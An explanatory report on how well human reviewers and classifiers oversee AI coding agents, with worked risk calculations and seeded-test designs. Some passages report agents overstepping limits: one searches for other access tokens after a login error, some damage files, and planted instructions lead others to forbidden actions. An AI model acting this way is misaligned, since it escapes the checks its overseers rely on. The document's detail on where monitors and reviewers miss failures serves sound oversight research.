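According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate could reflect careless clicking, but perfect reviewers would also approve 97 percent if 3 percent of the commands were bad. A change in the approval rate over time might seem more informative.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for such a change among people who review code written by AI agents. They used public records from GitHub, a platform where developers propose and review changes to software. Their sample covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten proposals from agents. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal parts, or deciles.

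Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of proposals in the first decile and 42.4 percent in the last. The share of reviews that requested changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines of code fell 22 percent, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the first and second halves of their own reviews, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so.

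One explanation is habituation, in which people scrutinize requests less after seeing many similar, mostly harmless ones. The other is justified trust. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, or the code may have improved because developers updated the agents during the study.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. In their view, a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. They also found that the typical proposal did not get smaller, so later ones were not obviously easier to review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

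The comments are weaker evidence than they seem, because reviewers often comment to point out a problem. If the code has fewer problems, a reviewer who reads every line will approve more and comment less. Review times are also inconclusive. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but proposals could have spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Habituation and justified trust can produce the same approval rate, so the rate alone is not enough to tell them apart. In the invented example below, reviewers approve all good code and some of the defective code.

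| | Defective proposals per 100 | Share of defects caught | Approvals per 100 | Defects approved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 20 | 70% | 86 | 6 |
| **Later, with better code** | 10 | 70% | 93 | 3 |
| **Later, with habituated reviewers** | 20 | 35% | 93 | 13 |

Approvals rise from 86 to 93 whether the code improves or the engineer becomes habituated. Half as many defects get through if the code improves, but more than twice as many do if the engineer becomes habituated. The retailer would therefore learn little from a chart of its engineer's approval rate. It needs to know how many of the wrong commands the engineer caught.

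### Why people miss rare failures

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain the target. In the first experiment on it, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

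The effect also appears among experts in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep the share of cancers at about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30 percent. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

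Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so the signs of those seven were visible. Apart from prevalence, the two settings also differed in that the laboratory readings had no effect on patients. But that difference should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, where they missed more cancers.

A reviewer can miss a target because they can't distinguish it from harmless cases or because they demand more evidence before raising an alarm. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these two causes. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report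 larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices.

At the retailer, a German price that drops by 6 percent could be a conversion error or a discount. If half of the price changes that reach the engineer are wrong, it makes sense to check which it is. If one in a thousand is wrong, the engineer will probably assume it's a discount, and will nearly always be right.

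Reviewers may also miss failures because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of searches, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

These experiments used images, so their exact numbers don't apply to commands or code. If the same effect occurs there, improving a filter so that it lets fewer harmful commands through will make the engineer less likely to notice each one that remains. A catch rate measured before the improvement would then overstate how often the engineer catches harmful commands afterwards.

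### Wrong advice to professionals

The reviewers described so far had to find a problem in a machine's work or in an image. Automation bias arises when a machine also suggests the answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

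Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Their accuracy on the top diagnosis was 90.5 and 76.1 percent, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the physicians given flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in only about 62 percent of the other three.

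The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than from errors misleading the other. But the averages may understate the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice, because only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which established trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists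 and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

People can also reject a lot of advice without catching what is wrong with it. The European Commission's research centre gave about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals rejected the advice in 45 percent of cases, whichever system it came from. The European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

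The task may have made the bias almost impossible to see, because a single rejected applicant doesn't reveal discrimination. It often becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. The retailer has the same problem with an agent that cancels orders unfairly, so it should not treat how often its engineer overrides the agent as evidence that the engineer would notice the unfairness.

### Visible and silent failures

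People review AI's work much better when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective but able to pass the automated checks, or defective in a way that made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but often missed the defects that passed.

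People were often highly confident when they missed failures. Some had performed only generic checks, such as running the program without testing the part that mattered. Others never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, or saw such evidence and misread it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar habit among experienced developers, who tend to assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

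When a check fails, the person overseeing the system knows to look and can concentrate on what went wrong. The retailer's engineer may therefore be quite reliable when the monitor reports missing records, but unreliable when a faulty price conversion triggers no alert. Most of the failures on the retailer's list trigger no alert.

The participants' confidence also suggests that asking people whether they would catch a failure is not a reliable way to measure oversight. To find out whether its engineer would notice a wrong currency, the retailer has to test the engineer with one.

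### Running a seeded test

A seeded test places a known failure among a reviewer's normal work to measure whether the reviewer catches it. Airports routinely do this with X-ray machines that project stored images of weapons and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer responds. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images. At many airports, officers who score too low must retrain and pass a test before resuming screening.

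The retailer could run its own test as follows:

1. **Choose failures that get past the other safeguards.** Pass each candidate through the filter and the monitor, and discard any that they stop, so that the result is a conditional catch rate. A past error with different products, such as another double conversion, is a good candidate.
2. **Make them look like ordinary work.** Officers and other screeners in the airport study rated 34 percent of the projected images as visibly artificial or unrealistic, such as a gun lying in plain view on a purse. A reviewer who notices that a case looks fake hasn't shown that they would catch a real one.
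3. **Make approval harmless.** Anthropic changed only the text on the screen. The retailer could send an approved test command to a copy of the database.
4. **Define a catch in advance.** Evans and colleagues asked their radiologists to mark where the cancer was. Similarly, the engineer should have to name the fault. Refusing a command because it arrived late on a Friday does not count.
5. **Cover the conditions of real work.** Place the tests at random times, including the end of long sessions, when Anthropic's testers caught the least.
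6. **Count false alarms.** Record how often the engineer refuses harmless commands.

Staff can know about the tests without knowing when they occur. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case during routine work.

### How many tests are enough

The number of tests depends on the catch rate the retailer wants to demonstrate. As with the alarm drills, catching 29 of 29 supports a rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, because an engineer whose true rate was exactly 90 percent would catch all 29 less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). NASA's standard method for testing people who inspect spacecraft parts for cracks also requires at least 29 specimens with known flaws, as well as flawless ones to measure false alarms (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD)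 Demonstration*).

If the retailer wants to allow one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none. With 46 tests, the sum is

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048

With 45 tests it would be slightly above 5 percent, so 46 is the minimum. The table gives the minimum for other catch rates, all at 95 percent confidence.

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
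|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| **70%** | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| **90%** | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| **99%** | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The retailer has to choose how many tests to run and how many misses to allow before it starts. If it plans 29 tests, sees one miss and then continues to 46, the engineer gets two chances to pass. An engineer with a true catch rate of 90 percent would then pass about 7 percent of the time, more than the 5 percent that the stated confidence allows.

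An engineer who fails the test may still catch 90 percent or more of failures. Someone who catches 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of catching 29 in a row. Reporting the measured rate with its lower confidence limit is therefore more informative. If the engineer catches 25 of 29, the measured rate is 86 percent, and the true rate is at least about 71 percent with 95 percent confidence. The lower figure gives the retailer a cautious estimate of the remaining risk.

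The result applies only to the kind of failure tested, so a test with 29 wrong currencies doesn't show how often the engineer would catch deleted customer notes. If the retailer mixes several kinds of failure in one test, the average catch rate may hide a kind the engineer never catches. The retailer also needs to vary the examples, since 29 nearly identical errors would mostly test whether the engineer remembers the first one.

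### Why frequent tests flatter the result

Seeded tests make failures more common, and people catch common failures more often. Suppose the engineer reviews 400 commands a day, five days a week, and one in 1,000 is harmful. One seeded test a week would raise the share of harmful commands from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, which the engineer would hardly notice, but completing 29 tests at that rate would take more than six months. If the retailer ran all 29 in one day, almost 7 percent of that day's commands would be harmful, about 70 times the normal share.

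A hospital that relied on the laboratory result from the mammogram study would expect 12 missed cancers in every 100 and get 30.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured the effect of seeding directly. Students searched for rare letters on a screen, and in some blocks the researchers added extra searches with known targets. In one experiment, the extra searches raised the share of original, unseeded targets that students found from 68 to 76 percent, so they improved the performance they were meant to measure. In another experiment, students looked for two letters but saw only one of them in the extra searches. They got better at finding only that letter.

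A team can collect results faster without overloading anyone. If five engineers each receive one seeded test a week, the retailer has 29 results within six weeks. Evans and colleagues did something similar by treating the whole radiology practice as one observer, with about eight test cases per radiologist. But the result is a team average, which can hide one engineer who approves everything.

The retailer could also seed failures often and indefinitely, as airports do. The seeded failures then become part of the working conditions, so the measured rate remains valid, but only while the seeding continues. That rate still would not cover failures unlike the seeded ones.

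Evidence that seeding improves detection in practice is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection of rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image.

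The retailer should tell its engineer about each seeded failure they missed, but confirming every routine approval might make the engineer less likely to refuse the next harmful request. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies that told people after every decision whether they were right. When failures are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was wrong.

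## Calculating the risk left after the human check

To turn a catch rate into a risk estimate, the retailer needs three more numbers: how many actions the agent takes, what share of them would cause harm, and what share of the harmful ones the filter lets through. Then:

harmful actions left = actions × harmful share × filter miss rate × (1 − conditional catch rate)

The first three factors give the number of harmful actions that get past the filter. The last factor is the share of those that the engineer approves. It uses the conditional catch rate, which is the engineer's catch rate on failures that the filter missed. If the retailer adds another safeguard, the retailer also multiplies by that safeguard's miss rate on the harmful actions that got past all the earlier ones.

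### When miss rates can be multiplied

A retailer that has tested its filter and its engineer separately can multiply their miss rates only if the two are independent, meaning that the engineer does no worse on the harmful commands the filter missed than on the rest. In that case, if the filter misses 11 percent of harmful commands and the engineer misses 50 percent, together they miss 5.5 percent.

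*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the remaining risk depends on the assumption that safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10 percent of the time, and ten safeguards are no better than one.

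Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods, ways of making a model behave as people intend, against seven conditions that could defeat them. The methods that are cheapest to use today share almost all of their weaknesses, largely because they adjust the same kind of pre-trained model. One of them trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which stops working when people cannot tell whether an answer is right. An overseer would have the same difficulty with those answers. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failure rates.

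Two safeguards can fail together even if neither influences the other, simply because some cases are hard for both. Suppose that half of the harmful commands look suspicious and half look like ordinary work:

| | Filter misses | Engineer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious commands** | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| **Ordinary-looking commands** | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| **Average** | 11% | 50% | 8.2% |

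Within each row, the filter's misses and the engineer's misses are independent, so multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct combined rate. Across all commands, the filter and the engineer together miss 8.2 percent, more than the 5.5 percent given by multiplying their overall miss rates. The combined rate is higher because most of what the filter misses looks ordinary, and the engineer catches only about 25 percent of it, half the engineer's overall rate.

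Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general rule for a program that writes code and a checker that looks for its flaws. The same algebra applies to a filter and an engineer:

share missed by both = product of the separate miss rates + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. In the example, it is 2.7 percentage points (8.2 minus 5.5).

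Software engineers have measured this effect in programs written separately to the same specification. In a 1986 experiment, programs by 27 programmers failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

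Shared failures reduce the value of a second check but don't necessarily eliminate it. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independence would have allowed. With programs from a single model, voting achieved less than 30 percent. The retailer can't assume that its filter and engineer fail independently or that they always fail together, so it needs data on both.

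### The conditional catch rate in Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides such data, because the company also ran its classifier on the dangerous commands the testers saw. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Together with the published totals, these counts determine the whole table:

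| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic does not publish a conditional catch rate, so the rates here are calculated from its counts. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval: about 2 to 11 percent). They refused 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked, or 14.6 percent. They were about a third as likely to refuse a dangerous command when the classifier had missed it as when the classifier had blocked it.

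If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, about 910 × 116 / 1,053 = 100 commands would have got past both. In fact, 110 did. Ghanem proposes measuring shared failure by dividing the observed number by the expected one. The ratio here is only 1.1, which looks close to independence, but it could not have been much higher because the testers missed 86 percent of all commands. The catches show the difference better. The testers stopped 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, compared with about 16 expected under independence. A shortfall that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments.

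The 5.2 percent figure is based on six catches, and the true uncertainty may be wider than the interval. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If a few commands appeared many times, the 116 misses could involve only a handful of distinct problems.

Some of the 116 may also have been harmless in context, and the classifier and the testers would then have been right to allow them. If 40 were harmless and all six refusals concerned the other 76, the conditional catch rate would be 8 percent.

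The counts don't explain why the testers did worse on the classifier's misses. Tiredness is unlikely to be the reason. The classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout the sessions, so its misses should not have been concentrated among the late prompts. Perhaps the commands it missed looked more ordinary, but Anthropic has not published them.

The experiment also did not test people reviewing commands that a classifier had already filtered. The testers saw a dangerous command whether or not the classifier would have blocked it. In a real system, the classifier would remove most of the dangerous commands first, and people are more likely to miss problems that are rare. Reviewers might also be less careful because they know the classifier is there. But a reviewer with a better display or knowledge of the business might catch far more than 5.2 percent.

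### A million actions

Suppose that an agent takes a million actions and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, an invented share. That makes 100 harmful actions. A filter that misses 11 percent, as Anthropic's classifier did in the experiment, lets 11 of them through. The human check then leaves the following:

| Conditional catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | No human check | 11.0 |
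| **5.2%** | Testers, on commands the classifier missed | 10.4 |
| **13.6%** | Testers, on all dangerous commands | 9.5 |
| **90%** | Process industry, for practised responses to clear alarms | 1.1 |

The retailer would get the 13.6 percent row by multiplying separate miss rates. The 90 percent row shows what an approver would have to achieve, and Anthropic's data contains no evidence that the testers came near it.

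At 400 commands a day and 250 working days a year, the retailer's engineer would need ten years to review a million actions. The engineer would stop a harmful action about once every 17 years with a conditional catch rate of 5.2 percent, and about once a year with a rate of 90 percent. Halving the filter's miss rate would stop 5.5 harmful actions per million without any human check, almost ten times as many as the engineer stops at 5.2 percent.

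These results are averages. If an average of 1.1 harmful actions are left and the failures occur independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about two in three (1 − e^−1.1). If 30 copies of the agent make the same mistake on the same night, the retailer may instead have several years with no harmful actions, followed by 30 at once.

The figures in the last column also depend on the invented share of harmful actions. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, they would all be ten times as high. The comparison between human checks would stay the same, but the retailer might no longer find the remaining risk acceptable.

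A count of actions leaves out severity, so the retailer should apply the formula to each failure class separately and multiply each result by the cost of that failure. Suppose ten of the 11 remaining actions are pricing errors costing €500 each, and one deletes customer records at a cost of €200,000. An engineer who catches nine of the pricing errors has a catch rate of 82 percent but prevents only about 2 percent of the loss.

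### A reviewer who sees only flagged actions

Companies often have people review only the actions that an automated filter has flagged, which saves a lot of work. But these reviewers have a conditional catch rate of zero, because they never see the actions the filter missed. In the example, 11 harmful actions remain however careful the reviewers are.

Claude Code's auto mode has a fallback of this kind. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another route. According to Anthropic, the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The fallback can stop an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, but it can't catch a harmful action that the classifier allowed.

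A person who can release blocked actions may even increase the risk. The filter in the example blocks 89 harmful actions. If the engineer refused only 14.6 percent of them, as the testers did with commands the classifier had blocked, 76 would go ahead in addition to the 11 that the filter missed, for a total of 87. That estimate is probably too high, because people would probably look harder at a command they knew a filter had blocked. The calculation is different for a monitor that raises alerts without blocking anything, because an alert prevents harm only if somebody responds to it.

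*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in American food-assistance payments and compares reviewing only the cases an AI flags with combining flag review and ordinary review. Even if the AI catches every error of the types it can detect, flag review alone misses the other types, which ordinary review can find in unflagged cases. In the combined design, however, flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards, so nobody checks the case again if the person handling the flag fails to correct the error.

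Reviewing unflagged actions at random would achieve little for the retailer. In the example, 11 of the roughly 995,000 unflagged actions are harmful, or about 1 in 90,000, so a random 1 percent sample would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. Choosing actions to review by failure class works better. If price changes make up 2 percent of all actions but account for six of the 11 failures, an engineer who reviews every price change looks at 20,000 actions, of which about 1 in 3,300 is harmful.

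The reviewer also has to see the part of the action that shows the failure. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with invented detection rates for malicious instructions hidden in documents that a model retrieves. In their example, adding a filter that reads only the user's request reduces successful attacks from 80 to 76 percent, because the instructions are in the documents. An engineer who cannot see currencies would miss a currency error for the same reason.

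### The workload from false alarms

Reviewing flags takes work because most of them are false. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless actions, close to the 0.4 percent that Anthropic measured on its own staff's work. Of 999,900 harmless actions, it flags about 5,000. It also flags 89 harmful ones, so the share of flags that are real is

89 / (89 + 5,000) ≈ 1.7 percent

Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged actions are harmful, even though the filter correctly passes 99.5 percent of harmless actions and flags 89 percent of harmful ones. Harmless actions are so much more common that the 0.5 percent flagged by mistake account for most of the flags.

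If each flag takes two minutes to check, the reviewer spends almost two hours on flags for every real one. The retailer would get about two flags a day and a real one roughly every six weeks. Checking them takes little time, but the reviewer gets used to false alarms. A company whose agents take a million actions a day would need about 170 hours of review a day, or more than 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

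A stricter filter misses less but adds to this workload. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, missed fewer overeager actions than both stages together, but it blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones, compared with 0.4 percent. Over the million actions, it would catch about ten more harmful ones but raise about 81,000 more false alarms, which is more than any person could sort through with care. That is nearly 8,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch.

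Even a low false-alarm rate per action can mean frequent interruptions. At a rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 25 checked actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false block. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce a figure that high, so it doesn't show how many blocks were justified.

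### The case that people and AI err differently

Some researchers expect human checks to add more protection than Anthropic's counts suggest. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that a fallible person and an imperfect AI system can be much safer together, because people get tired and lose focus while the system does not. If a person finds 80 percent of hazards and an AI system finds 70 percent, Radpour calculates that both miss only 6 percent. Even if the person is tired and finds only half, both would miss only 15 percent.

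Those figures come from multiplying the miss rates, so they assume that the human's errors are independent of the AI's, which is what needs to be shown. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, and considers this the most dangerous case.

The best evidence for Radpour's side comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in which people and AI models answered 3,957 questions on tasks that included recognising unsafe agent plans and deceptive behaviour. The majority answer of three people was correct on 36.7 percent of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors were with each other (0.60), so a person added more new information than a second model would have.

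People and AI also seem to notice different things. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people recognised deceptive agent behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a wrong allocation amount. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI judges tend to miss omissions in clinical notes. In another study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of either. If people are also better than AI at noticing what an agent left out, the retailer's engineer might notice that the agent didn't update the Austrian shop, while a filter that judges one command at a time would miss it.

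Two other studies allow the same comparison as Anthropic's counts. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's results with radiologists' original readings of 454 mammograms from women with cancer. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared AI with a majority vote of experts on 89 research proposals. The table gives the share of cases that people got right. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the published counts or rates, except for the 36.7 percent figure.

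| Study | All cases | Cases the AI got right | Cases the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, dangerous commands | 13.6% | 14.6% | 5.2% |
| **Jung and colleagues**, cancers | 53.5% | 76% | 21% |
| **Shi and colleagues**, safety questions | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| ***LLMs learn scientific taste***, research proposals | 42% | 43% | 39% |

People did worse on the AI's errors in all four studies. Only the result for research proposals is close to what independence would predict, and its figure of 39 percent is imprecise because the sample contained 33 AI errors. In the cancer study, doctors found some of the cancers only with ultrasound or other examinations, so those mammograms may have contained no sign of cancer for either reader to find.

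Even so, a mediocre reviewer can be worth having. If the retailer's engineer caught 36.7 percent of the filter's misses, 7 harmful actions would remain instead of 11. But the retailer can't assume that rate. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models often fail, and they combined the answers of three people. On two-answer questions, someone who guesses will also correct half of a model's errors. And because the filter already catches 89 percent of harmful commands, the ones it misses may be harder to recognize.

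The human check needs both a reasonable catch rate and errors that differ from the filter's. Even if Anthropic's testers had been fully independent of the classifier, their conditional catch rate would have been only 13.6 percent.

To find out whether its engineer meets both requirements, the retailer would have to give the same known failures to the engineer and the filter and record all four outcomes, as in the table of Anthropic's counts. If the filter misses 11 percent of harmful commands, the retailer would need about 264 of them to get 29 misses. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. A new filter misses different failures, so the old conditional rate no longer applies.

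The engineer should decide without seeing the filter's verdict or the agent's suggestions. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's success on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent when a model offered them three candidate answers, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but the fall is large. In the study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and adding the AI as a third reader worked better than conventional reading.

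The opposing case would hold for the retailer if the engineer caught about as large a share of the filter's misses as of its catches, including the severe failures, without refusing too many harmless commands. If the engineer caught 15 of the 29, the measured rate would be 52 percent, and the true rate would be at least about 35 percent with 95 percent confidence. Using the cautious 35 percent in the formula, we would expect about 7 of the 11 harmful actions to remain.

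## Changing what the person is asked to do

If the retailer's engineer stops few of the harmful commands that get past the filter, telling the engineer to be more careful probably won't help much. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The retailer can instead change the job by making some failures impossible, giving people more time, asking them fewer questions or showing them better evidence. All of these changes have drawbacks and can stop working unnoticed, so the retailer needs to know what to watch for.

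### Permissions and fixed limits

The most reliable change is still to remove the permission that makes a failure possible. For example, an agent with read-only access to live prices can write its proposed prices to a separate table. A simple program can then copy them to the live shop after further checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Denying the agent permission to change files protects them whether or not the user reads the prompt.

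Anthropic describes isolating an agent as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Staff therefore have a reason to grant a broad permission once and forget it. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. At the retailer, the warning signs would be temporary permissions that nobody withdraws and an agent using passwords meant for another purpose. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other access tokens.

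Some permissions have to stay because the job requires them, but the retailer can still set limits that no approval can lift. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes limits of different strengths. A deny rule blocks a matching command before the classifier sees it, and the user cannot override it. The user can override a "soft deny" rule by specifically asking for the action. An instruction in the conversation is weaker still, because the software may drop it when shortening a long conversation.

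In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic gate that no person could overrule. The gate traced which data had gone into each file and blocked any action that would break the user's instructions or whose history was incomplete. In 120 runs with planted malicious instructions, one agent did something forbidden in 52 runs without the gate and in 6 with it. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs with the gate. When the gate had only partial logs, the share of harmless runs completed fell to 77 percent.

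A limit on the text of a command is easy to get around, even by accident. If a rule forbids one deletion command, a script can delete the same rows another way. The retailer should therefore put its limits in the database, which could, for example, reject any price change in a shop that the task does not name. The retailer also has to check its settings, because a company that writes its own list of classifier rules in Claude Code discards every built-in rule in that list if it omits one keyword.

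A fixed limit may block the right repair in an emergency, and someone then has to change the limit through a separate procedure. If staff do this every week, or if the result it forbids keeps appearing in the database by another route, the limit is in the wrong place.

### Delays and reversible stages

Where the agent must be able to act, the retailer can lengthen the time between an action and any harm it causes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution. It would reserve previews and approvals for high-impact actions and let low-risk ones proceed with a log and a later check.

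Holding each mass email for 30 minutes would give a person time to notice a mistake and stop the email, which may take 15 minutes. The retailer could also send the email to 400 of its 40,000 customers first and wait an hour, so that if one of them complains, a person could stop it from going to the other 39,600.

A delay doesn't help when a sale lasts only an hour, and it prevents nothing unless somebody uses the time. Being able to undo an action can also make people check it less carefully beforehand. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before they start work. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the result or expected to inspect it later. One of the ten said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

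The retailer can detect this problem by checking its records for holds that expired before anyone opened the email, or emails that staff released within seconds. It should also practise restoring data, because an undo option that nobody has tried may not work.

Some failures happen too fast for a person to respond, however their task is designed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial plants, argues that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. It also argues that nobody should build the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

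### Fewer and larger decisions

If the engineer has two hours a day to approve 400 commands, each command gets 18 seconds. If those commands belong to 20 jobs and the engineer approves one plan per job instead, each plan gets six minutes.

Checking everything quickly is also unpleasant. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, which left about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge.

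Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People may well think harder about a plan, but the figures don't show this, because plans may simply need correcting more often.

A rejection also means something different in each case. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists "No, keep planning" as a possible answer to a plan, so a user can send a plan back over a matter of taste. Anthropic does not report how many rejected plans were harmful or how many harmful plans users accepted, so the contrast does not give a catch rate. It is still a reason for the retailer to test plan review with seeded failures.

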